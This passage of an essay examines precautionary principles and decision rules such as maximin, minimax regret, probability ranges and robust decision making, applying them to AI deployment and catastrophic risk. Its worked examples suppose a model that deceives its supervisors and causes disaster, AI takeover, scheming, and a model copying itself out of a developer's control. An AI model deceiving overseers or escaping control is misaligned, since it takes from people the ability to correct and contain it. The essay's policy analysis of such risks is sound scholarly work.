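A more demanding version followed in January 1998, when 32 scientists, activists, scholars and treaty negotiators met at the Wingspread conference centre in the United States. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, published the resulting statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Under the statement, when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", people should take precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully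 established scientifically". Whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof. The decision process must be open and democratic, include the people who could be affected, and examine every alternative, including not going ahead.

The philosophers Neil Manson and Per Sandin analysed the structure these statements share. Each specifies a level of harm, a level of knowledge and an action to take. Sandin adds a fourth element, how binding the action is, such as whether it is required or only permitted. Changing any of these elements produces a new principle. For example, the philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols proposed one that covers only catastrophes, with eight conditions for when people must take precautions.

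| | Rio | Wingspread | Hartzell-Nichols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Any harm to human health or the environment | Catastrophe only |
| Knowledge | Anything short of full scientific certainty | Some causal links not fully established | A stated minimum of knowledge about the threat |
| Action | Cost-effective measures | Precautionary measures | Measures that meet stated criteria for that threat |
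| How binding | States may not use uncertainty as an excuse for delay | People should act | People must act once the conditions hold |

A chatbot that sometimes gave bad medical advice would fall under the Wingspread principle but not under Hartzell-Nichols's. The Rio wording is mandatory, but it only forbids using uncertainty as a reason to postpone precautions. A government could comply with it and still take no precautions against AI for another reason, such as cost.

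### Choosing, weighing evidence and following a procedure

People also use precautionary principles for different purposes. Some are rules for choosing between options. The philosopher David Resnik, for instance, says we should take reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious.

Other precautionary principles are rules about evidence. A test for danger can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. Scientists usually try hardest to avoid false alarms, but regulators may reasonably prefer a false alarm to a missed poison. Toxicologists apply a similar caution when they set a limit for humans by dividing a dose that seems acceptable in animals, usually by 100. Critics object that giving evidence of danger more weight than evidence of safety will distort people's beliefs. The toxicologists' method avoids this because they can use the limit as a working assumption until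 better information arrives, without believing that humans are 100 times more sensitive than rats.

Procedural rules govern how people reach a decision but not what they decide. Wingspread's requirement of an open process is a procedural rule. The Rio principle can also be read as one, because it only excludes a certain kind of argument.

Suppose a developer can't tell whether its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. A rule about evidence might require the developer to assume that it could until tests show otherwise, much as Anthropic did with the model it protected in 2025. A rule about procedure might require the developer to consult outsiders and consider not deploying the model. Neither rule determines whether to deploy the model. That requires a rule for choosing, and most objections to precautionary principles are to rules of this kind.

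### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defines a strong precautionary principle as one that requires regulation of any possible danger to people or nature, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He argues that such a principle forbids both regulating and not regulating, because regulation carries possible risks too. For example, a ban on training frontier models could delay a cure or leave the field to a careless developer in a country without a ban, so the principle would rule out the ban as well as the training.

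Sunstein thinks weak precautionary principles like the Rio Declaration's are coherent but trivial, since no reasonable person demands absolute proof before taking any precaution. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel calls this criticism, together with the charge that strong principles are incoherent, the dilemma objection.

A good reply to the charge of triviality is that people have often opposed regulation on the grounds that nobody had conclusively proved harm, which the Rio principle forbids. Steel also thinks the principle restricts the methods we can use. Cost-benefit analysis needs numerical probabilities, so a regulator who insists on it when there are none will leave the threat unanswered. A developer that refused to add safeguards until somebody calculated the probability of a takeover would be making the same mistake.

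Steel also supports the principle with history. He found that delay had repeatedly led to serious and lasting harm, whereas the supposed cases of excessive precaution were mostly mild and easy to reverse. In one, American regulators only required a warning label on products containing saccharin. This is decent evidence for cheap safeguards on AI models, but much weaker evidence for a long halt to AI development, which would cost far more than a label.

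The charge of incoherence is harder to answer. One reply is that a threat should count only if there is some minimum of evidence for it. Alan Randall, an economist who defends a precautionary principle, points out that Sunstein's argument works only if any risk at all can trigger the principle and the risks of acting and not acting are about equal, which they usually are not. But Steel shows that requiring a minimum of evidence is not enough by itself, because the harms of the precaution may also meet that standard. This problem arises in AI, where critics can describe a credible route to a takeover and developers can describe a credible route by which a careless rival gets ahead.

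Sandin suggested instead that precaution is always relative to a particular danger. Surgeons who give antibiotics before an operation take a precaution against infection, and on his view the danger of breeding resistant bacteria is a separate question. Steel replies that nothing justifies leaving a plausible and significant harm out of a decision. His objection would also apply to a critic who counted only the danger of AI takeover.

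Other defenders of precaution argue that doing harm is worse than failing to do good. Steel replies that regulating is also an act, so a government does harm when its regulations cause harm. His reply has less force when a developer holds back its own model, because if nobody yet relies on the model, the company is only failing to provide a benefit.

### Steel's two constraints

Steel's solution is proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match how plausible and severe the threat is. He makes this precise with two constraints he calls consistency and efficiency.

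Consistency means that a principle cannot justify a precaution if the same principle, with the same standards of harm and evidence, also recommends against it. For example, the principle "if an action could possibly lead to catastrophe, do not do it" cannot justify a ban on training frontier models, because a ban could also lead to catastrophe by leaving development to a careless rival. Steel makes the same point about preemptive war, using the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example.

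The remedy is to require more evidence. A developer might adopt the principle "if experiments suggest that a model helps people make weapons, restrict access to it". This principle is consistent as long as there is no similar evidence that restricting access would be catastrophic. Steel proposes that the developer first choose a safety target and then use the least demanding standard of evidence that keeps the principle consistent. This stops the developer from raising the standard whenever a precaution looks inconvenient.

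The efficiency principle is to prefer the precaution with the smallest downsides among those that pass the consistency test. If giving a model only to vetted researchers would meet the safety target, efficiency rules out withholding it from everyone.

Munthe (2019) argues in *The Black Hole Challenge* that we can use efficiency to choose the least burdensome way to reach a given level of protection, but not to decide how much protection to seek. Most of the disagreement about AI is over how much to seek. Someone who wants better monitoring and someone who wants a two-year pause have different safety targets, and each can pursue their own efficiently.

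### Restricting the principle to catastrophes

Another reply to Sunstein is to reserve the principle for catastrophes, or only for irreversible ones. Sunstein has proposed a version of this himself. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner restricts the principle further, to cases where people would give up little they care about by taking precautions, though Steel objects that these cases are too easy to need a special principle.

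The restriction excludes most everyday risks. It does not help when both options could end in catastrophe, for example if stopping could let a reckless developer build an uncontrollable system first. Writers at Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, quote Sunstein's description of the hardest cases, in which the activity has large benefits, the worst outcome is catastrophic, and nobody can specify its probability. They think AI is such a case and that the principle probably does little to resolve it.

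Munthe worries that a principle for catastrophes has no natural stopping point. If the possible harm is the end of humanity, another year of research into the danger will always seem worth the money. Each such danger becomes a "black hole" that could consume all our resources. He compares the reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance of eternal torment is supposed to justify practising a religion. The mathematician Olle Häggström replied that the evidence for existential risks is better than the evidence for hell. Munthe answered that this helps only if we can say how good the evidence must be, and that any such threshold looks arbitrary.

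Munthe suggests two ways to limit precaution. One is to identify an option that is "good enough" in absolute terms, beyond which further precaution becomes much harder to justify, but he admits that nobody has worked out what makes an option good enough. The other is to fix in advance the points at which a precaution will end, because people are reluctant to start a vague and endless project, and reluctant to stop one once they have started. He slightly prefers the second solution, since the end points only have to be reasonable. An AI pause with a review date and a list of tests to finish by then would fit his advice.

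### Stefánsson's impossibility results

A precautionary principle can avoid Sunstein's objection and still give contradictory advice over a series of choices. Stefánsson (2018) proved this for two versions in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, building on a proof by Martin Peterson.

Stefánsson begins with the fact that most defenders of precaution accept some trade-offs. He says that most people who know AI could be catastrophic still support AI research because it promises benefits such as fewer traffic deaths and better medical diagnoses. Under the condition he calls Weak Archimedes, a better chance of ordinary benefits can make up for at least some non-negligible increase in the likelihood of a catastrophe. A principle that forbade every increase would violate this condition, so a defender has to overlook some of the risk. They can overlook small differences in risk or any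 risk below a threshold.

Suppose that differences in risk smaller than one percentage point don't count. (The proof needs only judgments that one outcome is more likely than another, but numbers make it easier to follow.) A developer has three versions of a model. The chance of catastrophe is 1% with the basic version, 1.6% with the improved one and 2.2% with the advanced one. Each upgrade is useful enough to make up for the extra 0.6 points of risk, so the improved version is at least as good as the basic one, and the advanced version is at least as good as the improved one. But the advanced version is 1.2 points riskier than the basic one, so the principle requires the developer to prefer the basic one.

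This violates transitivity, the condition that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Stefánsson proves that no rule can satisfy transitivity, Weak Archimedes and this version of the principle all at once. His proof also assumes that the likelihood of catastrophe could in theory rise far enough for the principle to apply, which he considers a harmless assumption.

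A threshold avoids this problem but creates another. Suppose the chance of catastrophe must stay below 1%, and five developers each have a model that does not affect the others. Each model carries a 0.3% chance of catastrophe if its developer deploys it and 0.1% if not, perhaps because someone could steal it. Both figures are well under the threshold, and the benefits make deployment the better choice in each case. But if all five developers deploy, the total chance is about 1.5%, compared with about 0.5% if none do. The principle therefore permits each deployment on its own but not all five together.

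Sub-alternative Dominance fails here. For example, if you prefer living in Boston to living in Miami in every season, this condition says you should prefer living in Boston all year. The condition applies only when the parts do not interact. Someone can sensibly prefer to have a few drinks on any given evening and still prefer never drinking to drinking every evening, because the harm builds up. Stefánsson shows that the threshold version conflicts with Sub-alternative Dominance even without such interaction, if it also allows trade-offs for risks that are not exactly at the threshold.

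Stefánsson would give up the precautionary principle as a rule for choosing, because he thinks any good rule must allow trade-offs. Steel would keep the principle, and told Stefánsson that he takes the results to show which parts of standard decision theory he has to reject. Steel had earlier rejected Peterson's stronger condition, which required an increase in catastrophic risk to be *exactly* balanced by some benefit. He argued that nobody can say what the exact balance would be if we have only categories such as "some evidence" and "strong evidence". Weak Archimedes avoids this objection because it only requires the benefit to be large enough.

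The philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem suggests that defenders of precaution might reject even the weak condition, on the grounds that no ordinary benefit can make up for a greater chance of catastrophe. Stefánsson finds this too implausible to discuss seriously. That view would rule out any AI research that noticeably raised the risk of catastrophe, however many lives it saved.

A defender of thresholds can more easily give up Sub-alternative Dominance. But then a regulator can no longer approve chemicals one at a time and must consider every chemical that anyone might ever submit, which is impossible. For AI, though, the conflict helps show a problem with policies that judge each model separately. Nobody is currently in charge of the total danger, so it could grow well past what any developer would accept even if every developer stayed within its limits.

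These results apply only where people can compare likelihoods. In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson counts human extinction from AI among the dangers for which we arguably lack even comparative probabilities, so a defender of the principle could still apply it to that danger. But developers can often compare their options. For example, letting anyone download a model's weights is more likely to lead to misuse than hosting the model with filters, even if nobody can say how likely misuse is in either case. The results therefore matter more for decisions about deployment than for arguments about whether AI will end humanity.

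### When plausibility needs a probability

All the qualified principles depend on a judgment that some threats are plausible enough to act on. Resnik tries to make this judgment without probabilities, by asking whether a hypothesis is coherent, explains the evidence, and has precedents or close analogies. On his account a threat can be plausible even if we think it is almost impossible. Many very unlikely disasters would therefore count as plausible, and we couldn't decide how much to spend on each from its plausibility alone.

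The alternative is to use a probability as the threshold. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, argues that this fails for a different question, whether AI systems can suffer. Many philosophers want to protect any system that has a significant chance of being sentient, that is, of having experiences that feel good or bad. Jonathan Birch sets the threshold at a chance that it would be "irresponsible to ignore", without giving a number. McClelland replies that researchers disagree about what would count as a sign of consciousness in a machine, so any estimate has too wide a margin of error for anyone to be confident which side of the threshold a system falls on.

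Banning every system whose consciousness is uncertain doesn't help, because people would disagree about which systems to ban. Some are confident that current language models are not conscious, and others think it is an open question. People disagree about AI takeover in much the same way. Some think the danger is uncertain enough to justify precautions, and others think it can be safely dismissed.

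McClelland proposes asking whether a system has states that would feel good or bad *if* it were conscious, which is easier to answer than whether it is conscious. A system without such states cannot suffer and needs no protection. For a system that has them, a precautionary principle must still consider how likely it is to be conscious, so McClelland's question helps only to rule systems out. He therefore prefers to avoid building systems with such states.

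Developers can take a similar approach to dangerous abilities. A model that cannot help anyone make a biological weapon needs no safeguards against that use, whatever the probability of an attack. Testing for such an ability is also easier than testing for consciousness. But if the model has the ability, or the tests are inconclusive, the developer still has to decide how much precaution is enough.

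### Whether to deploy a model with uncertain abilities

Suppose tests show that a model can answer many of the questions an expert in biological weapons could answer, but nobody knows whether it would help a novice succeed in a laboratory. The developer could release the weights, host the model with filters and monitoring, offer it only to vetted researchers, or withhold it.

A weak principle, modelled on Rio's, would stop the developer from using a lack of proof of danger as a reason to skip or delay cost-effective filters. The developer could still release the weights on other grounds, for instance that the benefits of open research are worth the risk. The principle does not require anyone to show that this argument is correct.

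Under a proportionate principle like Steel's, the developer would start from a safety target, such as giving novices no significant help in making a weapon that could kill many people. Inconclusive tests of an expert-level model are some evidence that it would miss the target. Releasing the weights is the hardest option to defend, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. The developer would then check whether the precautions could themselves cause a comparable disaster. Withholding the model from everyone might slow work on vaccines, and if the evidence for that danger were as good as the evidence for the weapons danger, the principle could not consistently recommend withholding it. Limiting access to vetted users would avoid most of this problem. Hosting the model with filters would be cheaper than vetting users, so efficiency favours it if the filters are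 good enough to meet the target.

A strong principle would forbid deployment in any form, since even vetted researchers could misuse the model or leak what they learn. If it applied to every possible threat, it would also forbid withholding the model, because of the lost vaccines. Its supporters could avoid this contradiction by applying it only to new activities, so that not deploying is always allowed. This gives a clear answer, but only because it leaves the harms of caution out of the decision. Steel objected to the same omission in Sandin's argument about antibiotics.

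The proportionate principle is the most useful guide of the three, but applying it depends on knowing whether the filters would work. If the developer can't tell, it has to choose between a cheap option that might fail and a more expensive one that probably would not. Efficiency cannot settle that choice because it is a basis for comparing only precautions that meet the target.

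## Decision rules for missing or vague probabilities

Decision theorists have several rules for choosing between options without probabilities, or with only rough ones. The rules often lead to different choices, and applying them all to one example shows why. Suppose a developer has heard a credible argument that its next model could deceive its supervisors and cause a disaster. The developer doesn't know whether this failure mode is real. It can proceed as planned, delay while it adds safeguards, or stop the project. The table gives a value for each outcome, chosen only for illustration.

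| | Failure mode is not real | Failure mode is real |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1000 |
| Delay and add safeguards | 85 | −100 |
| Stop | 0 | −50 |

Delaying gives up a small part of the benefit if the danger is not real, but the safeguards prevent most of the harm if it is. Stopping still leads to a loss of 50 when the danger is real, perhaps because another developer runs into the same problem. Proceeding is best in the first column and stopping is best in the second, so the developer needs a way to weigh the columns.

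### Rules that use no probabilities

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes here are −1000 for proceeding, −100 for delaying and −50 for stopping, so the developer stops. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, maximin only requires people to rank the outcomes from best to worst, so the developer could reach this answer without any numbers.

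But maximin ignores everything except the worst case. The developer would still stop if proceeding were worth a million when the danger is not real, or if everyone agreed that the danger was almost certainly not real. The answer also depends on which outcomes somebody thought to include. Suppose we add the possibility that stopping, unlike a short delay, lets a careless rival cause an even worse disaster, with a value of −1100. The developer would then delay, however far-fetched that possibility was. Anyone using maximin therefore needs a test like Hansson's to decide which possibilities to include in the table.

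Minimax regret partly accounts for the benefits an option gives up. The regret of an outcome is the difference between its value and the best value in the same column. If the danger is not real, the regrets are 0 for proceeding, 15 for delaying and 100 for stopping. If it is real, they are 950, 50 and 0. The developer chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is delaying, because the maximums are 950, 50 and 100. Unlike maximin, this rule requires numerical values, because a ranking does not show how far apart the outcomes are.

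In an example from Hansson, maximin and minimax regret lead to opposite choices about a precaution that might not work. A lake seems to be dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save it, but the lake might also recover without help or die regardless, and the chemical would harm land animals that drink the water. Hansson assigns a value of −12 to the death of the lake and −5 to the harm to the animals. Maximin favors doing nothing, because the worst outcome is −17 with the chemical and −12 without it. Minimax regret favors adding the chemical, because the largest regret is 5 with it and 7 without it.

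Hansson prefers maximin as an account of precaution because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst outcome. Others prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits. AI developers often don't know whether a safeguard will work, so under maximin they could reject a promising one just because they might pay for it and suffer the disaster anyway.

A stranger problem with minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the developer could also drop the model and have its staff build defences against other companies' models. This would be worth −50 if the danger is not real and 20 if it is. The best value in the second column is now 20 instead of −50, so the maximum regret for delaying rises from 50 to 120. For stopping it is still 100, and for the new option it is 150. The developer now stops instead of delaying, even though it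 has learned nothing new about either and has rejected the new option. Although it is arguably natural for regret to depend on what else you could have done, this means a developer could change its own decision by listing options it would never take.

A third approach is to give the columns equal weight. The average is −450 for proceeding, −7.5 for delaying and −25 for stopping, so the developer delays. This result depends on how we divide up the possibilities, even though equal weights look neutral. We could split the case where the danger is real into two columns, one where the failure appears during training and one where it appears after release. With the same values and a weight of one third per column, delaying averages about −38 and stopping about −33, so the developer stops. If we instead listed 61 ways for the danger not to be real and one way for it to be real, the developer would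 proceed. Belrose and Pope raised the same objection to counting arguments for scheming.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed taking a weighted average of each option's best and worst outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes the weight as a measure of how optimistic the decision-maker is. If *a* is the weight on the best outcome, the values are:

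- Proceed: 100*a* − 1000(1 − *a*) = 1100*a* − 1000
- Delay: 85*a* − 100(1 − *a*) = 185*a* − 100
- Stop: 0*a* − 50(1 − *a*) = 50*a* − 50

The developer stops if *a* is below about 0.37, proceeds if it is above about 0.984, and delays if it is in between. When *a* is zero, the rule is the same as maximin.

Only an extreme optimist would proceed. But *a* describes the developer's temperament rather than the evidence, so two companies with identical test results could make different decisions, and no further test would show which had the right value of *a*. If the table had more than two columns, the rule would also ignore every outcome between the best and the worst.

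### When maximin is reasonable

The best-known defence of maximin comes from political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own position in it. He argued that they would use maximin and therefore judge a society by how well its worst-off members live.

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) replied with an example about two jobs. You live in New York and must choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job starts tomorrow, so you would have to fly, and there is a tiny chance that the plane will crash. Maximin requires you to take the New York job, however unlikely the crash and however much you prefer the Chicago job. Someone who followed this rule could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

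Harsanyi thought it extremely irrational to let an unlikely event settle a decision no matter how small its probability. He accepted that maximin sometimes gives sensible advice, but only when the option it picks has the highest or nearly the highest expected utility. (Utility measures how much someone values an outcome.) When maximin and expected utility maximization differ a lot, he thought maximin was always wrong.

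The example is convincing partly because we know that plane crashes are rare. Rawls did not recommend maximin for situations like this, and he set conditions for using it. Gardiner uses similar conditions to say when a precautionary principle should apply:

1. Probabilities are unavailable, or there is good reason to doubt them.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
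3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic.

The first three come from Rawls, and the fourth appears in Gardiner's later work. Buying insurance is an everyday case that fits them.

In *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, Gardiner (2004) argued that climate change plausibly meets the first three conditions. Some of the predicted outcomes are catastrophic, and nobody knows the probability of abrupt changes. The second condition is the most difficult, because cutting emissions costs money that people care about. Gardiner cited a widely accepted estimate that stabilising emissions would cost about 2% of world production. The economist Thomas Schelling had calculated that, with a permanent loss of that size, income per person in the United States would double by 2062 instead of 2060.

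AI arguably meets the first condition, because Christiano's figures are personal judgments and other experts reject them. Whether it meets the fourth depends on how credible you find the later steps toward a takeover.

The second condition is a serious obstacle to using maximin to justify a permanent stop. Nobody has shown that giving up all further AI development would cost as little as 2% of production, and people waiting for a cure care a great deal about what they might lose. A delay of a few months is closer to Gardiner's climate case. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition differently, as meaning that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. On that reading, human extinction might satisfy the condition whatever the benefits of AI, but we would have to accept that no ordinary benefit can make up for even the smallest increase in the risk, a view Stefánsson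 found too implausible to discuss.

The third condition is easier to check against the table. If −1000 represents a takeover, the worst outcome of proceeding is clearly unacceptable. But maximin also rules out delaying, whose worst outcome is −100. If that loss would be tolerable, the third condition does not hold for delaying, and the developer has no good reason to use maximin to choose between delaying and stopping. Gardiner's conditions therefore give decent support for not proceeding without safeguards, but much weaker support for stopping.

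Martin Peterson has proposed a similar rule, which removes any option that has a non-zero probability of an outcome worse than some fixed level and leaves the choice among the rest to another rule. With the level set at −500, the developer can no longer proceed but may delay or stop. But "non-zero" is too strict, since Harsanyi's traveller still couldn't board the plane.

### The Bayesian reply

Harsanyi describes maximin and related rules as the prevailing view among decision theorists from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s. People then noticed how often these rules led to unacceptable decisions, and most theorists moved to the Bayesian view, which Harsanyi shared. Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, and you can have a degree of belief about something that has never happened. On this view, a developer can still have a probability for an AI catastrophe even though none has occurred.

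The argument for this relies on a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. He started with conditions that a rational person's preferences should arguably meet. You should be able to compare any two options, and your preferences should be transitive. If two options give the same result when some event does not happen, your preference between them should depend only on what they give when it does. Savage called this the sure-thing principle. He proved that anyone who meets these and a few more technical conditions will choose as if they were maximising expected utility with a particular set of probabilities.

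A developer that meets the conditions therefore reveals a probability through its choices, even if it claims to have none. This is a strong argument against using maximin in the example. A Bayesian would stop rather than delay only if the probability that the danger is real were above about 63%, so a developer that stops while believing the danger is unlikely is acting as if it believed the danger was likely.

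The best-known evidence against the Bayesian view comes from Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. In the standard version of his example, an urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You will draw one ball, and you can choose between two bets:

- $100 if the ball is red
- $100 if the ball is black

You then choose between two more:

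- $100 if the ball is red or yellow
- $100 if the ball is black or yellow

Many people choose red in the first pair, and black or yellow in the second. No set of probabilities can explain both choices. If *r*, *b* and *y* are the probabilities of the three colours, preferring red to black means that *r* is greater than *b*. Preferring black or yellow to red or yellow means that *b* + *y* is greater than *r* + *y*, so *b* is greater than *r*. These choices violate the sure-thing principle, because the two pairs differ only in that a yellow ball pays nothing in the first and $100 in the second.

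People make these choices because they prefer known odds. The chance of red is exactly one third and the chance of black or yellow is exactly two thirds, while the other two bets have unknown odds. Ellsberg saw this behaviour as deliberate and orderly. He noted that people who choose this way act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimate, though they don't expect the worst.

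The choices may not be rational, and they may be less common than people usually think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) cites experiments in which fewer people made them. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein explain them as a habit carried over from ordinary life, where someone who offers you a bet probably knows more about the odds than you do.

I think an example from Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin is harder to dismiss. In it, you can bet on three tennis matches. You know the players in the first are evenly matched. You know nothing about the players in the second. In the third, you know one player is much better but not which one. You should presumably give each player a 50% chance in every match, but it seems reasonable to bet only on the first.

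A developer might likewise treat a 1% estimate from thousands of relevant tests differently from a 1% guess. A Bayesian can accept part of this, because new evidence would change the guess more easily, so waiting for evidence is more valuable. But if the developer has to decide now and will never learn more, a Bayesian treats both figures the same way.

Other critics question whether people should have exact probabilities. The philosopher Mark Kaplan says that if someone forces you to name a figure and you answer 0.8, that doesn't mean you had any reason to choose it. Hansson argues that the Bayesian ideal of a definite probability for every statement is far beyond human abilities. To think at all, we have to treat most of our beliefs as simply true for the time being. An engineer working on one part of a machine, for example, takes the reliability of the other parts for granted.

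These are good objections to inventing a precise figure. But they don't justify maximin, because a developer that cannot choose between 2% and 5% may still be confident that the probability is below 50%.

### Using a range

A developer with this limited knowledge can replace the single probability with a set of them. If the developer thinks the probability that the danger is real could be anything from 0.1% to 20%, each option has a range of expected values.

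| | Expected value at 20% | Expected value at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −120 | 98.9 |
| Delay and add safeguards | 48 | 84.8 |
| Stop | −10 | −0.05 |

A cautious rule is to choose the option with the highest minimum expected value, which here is delaying. The same rule accounts for the choices Ellsberg described. A bet on red has a higher minimum than a bet on black, because the chance of black could be as low as zero. A bet on black or yellow has a higher minimum than a bet on red or yellow, because the chance of red or yellow could be as low as one third.

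This still means acting as if the most pessimistic probability in the range were true. Ellsberg proposed a less extreme rule that takes a weighted average of the minimum expected value and the expected value under a best estimate, with more weight on the estimate the more confidence you have in it. If the developer's best estimate is 1%, proceeding has an expected value of 89 and delaying 83.15, so the estimate alone favours proceeding. But the minimums are −120 for proceeding and 48 for delaying, so the developer proceeds only if the weight on its best estimate is above about 97%, and would delay if it had serious doubts about that estimate.

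The philosopher Isaac Levi started from a more permissive rule, under which you may choose any option that is best for at least one probability in the range. Proceeding is best near the bottom of the range and delaying is best over the rest, so both are permissible. Stopping is not best anywhere in the range, so it is not permissible. Two people who disagree about whether the probability is 1% or 15% can therefore agree to reject stopping, but they would still have to choose between proceeding and delaying.

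Levi added two steps for choosing among the permissible options. You first keep those that best preserve your ability to take the others later, and then choose the one with the least bad worst outcome. Under these steps a developer delays, because it can still proceed afterwards and the worst outcome of delaying is −100 instead of −1000. Maximin is much less objectionable as a tie-breaker, because it then applies only to options that are best under some probability in the range.

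All of these rules depend on who sets the ends of the range. The rule of the highest minimum would lead the developer to proceed if the upper end were 1.5% and to stop if it were 70%. People who disagree about AI risk would probably disagree about the range too, though they might find it easier to agree on a wide range than on a single number.

If a developer tries to avoid the problem by using the widest possible range, from 0 to 1, the rule becomes maximin again, because the minimum expected value of each option is its worst outcome. The developer also could not learn from evidence, because the range would never narrow. No evidence can change a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and the probabilities in between still fill the whole range after an update.

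A range that leaves out the extremes does change with evidence. Suppose a test gives a result that is ten times more likely if the danger is real than if it is not. Updating each probability in the 0.1% to 20% range gives a new range of about 1% to 71%. The developer would now stop under the rule of the highest minimum, because at 71% the expected value is about −36 for stopping and about −47 for delaying.

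Rules for probability ranges can also give bad results over a series of decisions. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined someone offering you two bets, one after the other, on an event whose probability you don't know. Suppose the event is the toss of a coin of unknown bias. In the first bet, you lose 10 on heads and win 15 on tails, and the second bet is the reverse. If you take both, you are sure to gain 5. But the probability of heads could be anything, so each bet has a minimum expected value of −10. Someone who judges each bet separately by its minimum would refuse both and miss the guaranteed gain.

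Elga concluded that people should have exact probabilities. Others replied that some rules for probability ranges do rule out refusing both bets, and he later acknowledged this in a correction. In the coin version, you can avoid the mistake by deciding about both bets together. A developer that applied one of these rules separately to each new model could make a similar mistake, and would do better to compare plans that cover several models.

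A developer could also be cautious on the view that bad outcomes deserve extra attention whether or not we can assign exact probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes this view from the view that we should decide pessimistically when we cannot assign them. Buchak (2019) develops the former in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, arguing that rational people can differ in how much weight they give to worse outcomes, even if they agree on every probability and value.

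In one of her examples, a cautious person squares the probability of the better outcome and gives the rest of the weight to the worse one. If the developer did this with a probability of exactly 1% that the danger is real, the weight on the good outcome would fall from 0.99 to 0.9801. Proceeding would then be worth about 78 and delaying about 81, so the developer would delay, even though proceeding has the higher expected value. Unlike maximin, this method considers the benefits. If proceeding were worth 110 instead of 100 when the danger is not real, the developer would proceed.

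Buchak argues that when we take risks for other people and don't know how cautious they are, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. She applies this to future generations and climate policy. AI developers also take risks for people they have not consulted, so the argument seems to cover them. But it requires probabilities, so it would only help a developer that already had an estimate.

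### Finding out where a plan fails

Robust decision making starts with a plan rather than a forecast. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013), a summary for the research organisation RAND, recommends this method for policymakers who face a deeply uncertain future. Analysts use a computer model to test the plan in many possible futures, each with different assumptions. They look for conditions shared by the futures in which the plan fails, revise the plan to deal with those conditions, and test it again.

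The payoff table can serve as a small model of this kind. The value of −100 for delaying assumes that the safeguards work. If they fail, the outcome is −1000, the same as if the developer had proceeded. Combining five probabilities that the danger is real (0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%) with five probabilities that the safeguards would then fail (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%) gives 25 possible futures. We count delaying as a failure in each future where stopping has a higher expected value.

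The plan fails in four of the 25 futures. In three, the danger has a probability of 20% and the safeguards fail at least half the time. In the fourth, the danger has a probability of 10% and the safeguards always fail. So the developer should worry most about unreliable safeguards against a fairly likely danger. It could revise the plan to end the delay only after outside testers have tried to defeat the safeguards, and to stop the project if the testers succeed too often. The four failures do not mean the plan has a 16% chance of failing, because we have no reason to think the futures are equally likely.

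This method suits arguments about AI because people can use it without agreeing on a probability. A critic who believes the 20% figure and a developer who believes the 1% figure can both see that the plan depends on the safeguards, and both have a reason to test them. The method's main weakness is that it relies on a model, and nobody has a tested model of how an AI takeover would unfold. Analysts have to decide which assumptions to vary and how far, and the analysis cannot reveal a failure they did not include.

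Yakov Ben-Haim's *Info-Gap Decision Theory* (2006) describes a related method. You start with a best estimate and a minimum acceptable result, and work out how wrong the estimate could be before each option falls short of the minimum. You then choose the option that can withstand the largest error. Suppose the developer's best estimate is 1% and its minimum is an expected value of 0. Proceeding meets the minimum if the true probability is no more than about 9%, and delaying meets it up to about 46%. Stopping falls short at any probability above zero. The developer therefore delays.

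The answer changes if the developer wants a different minimum. With a minimum of 83, it would proceed, because proceeding meets the minimum up to a probability of about 1.5%, while delaying meets it only up to about 1.1%. With a minimum of −60, it would stop, because stopping meets that minimum at any probability. Info-gap analysis is therefore most useful when the developer has an independent reason for its minimum, such as a loss that would bankrupt the company. It also needs a best estimate to start from, which a plausibility argument doesn't provide.

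*Rebooting AI Governance* proposes using methods of this kind for AI governance. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends robust decision making for the policies that set out when developers will strengthen their safeguards. He argues that these policies work fairly well for decisions inside one company but leave out dangers that cross between fields or organisations. For example, they have no clear response to a model that copies itself out of a company's control but then fails to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it is.

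Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a library of such scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each submit a plan stating what they would do in each scenario and what would trigger those actions. The authority could then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans before a crisis. The proposal uses the idea of testing plans against many futures, but Mengesha does not run such a test.

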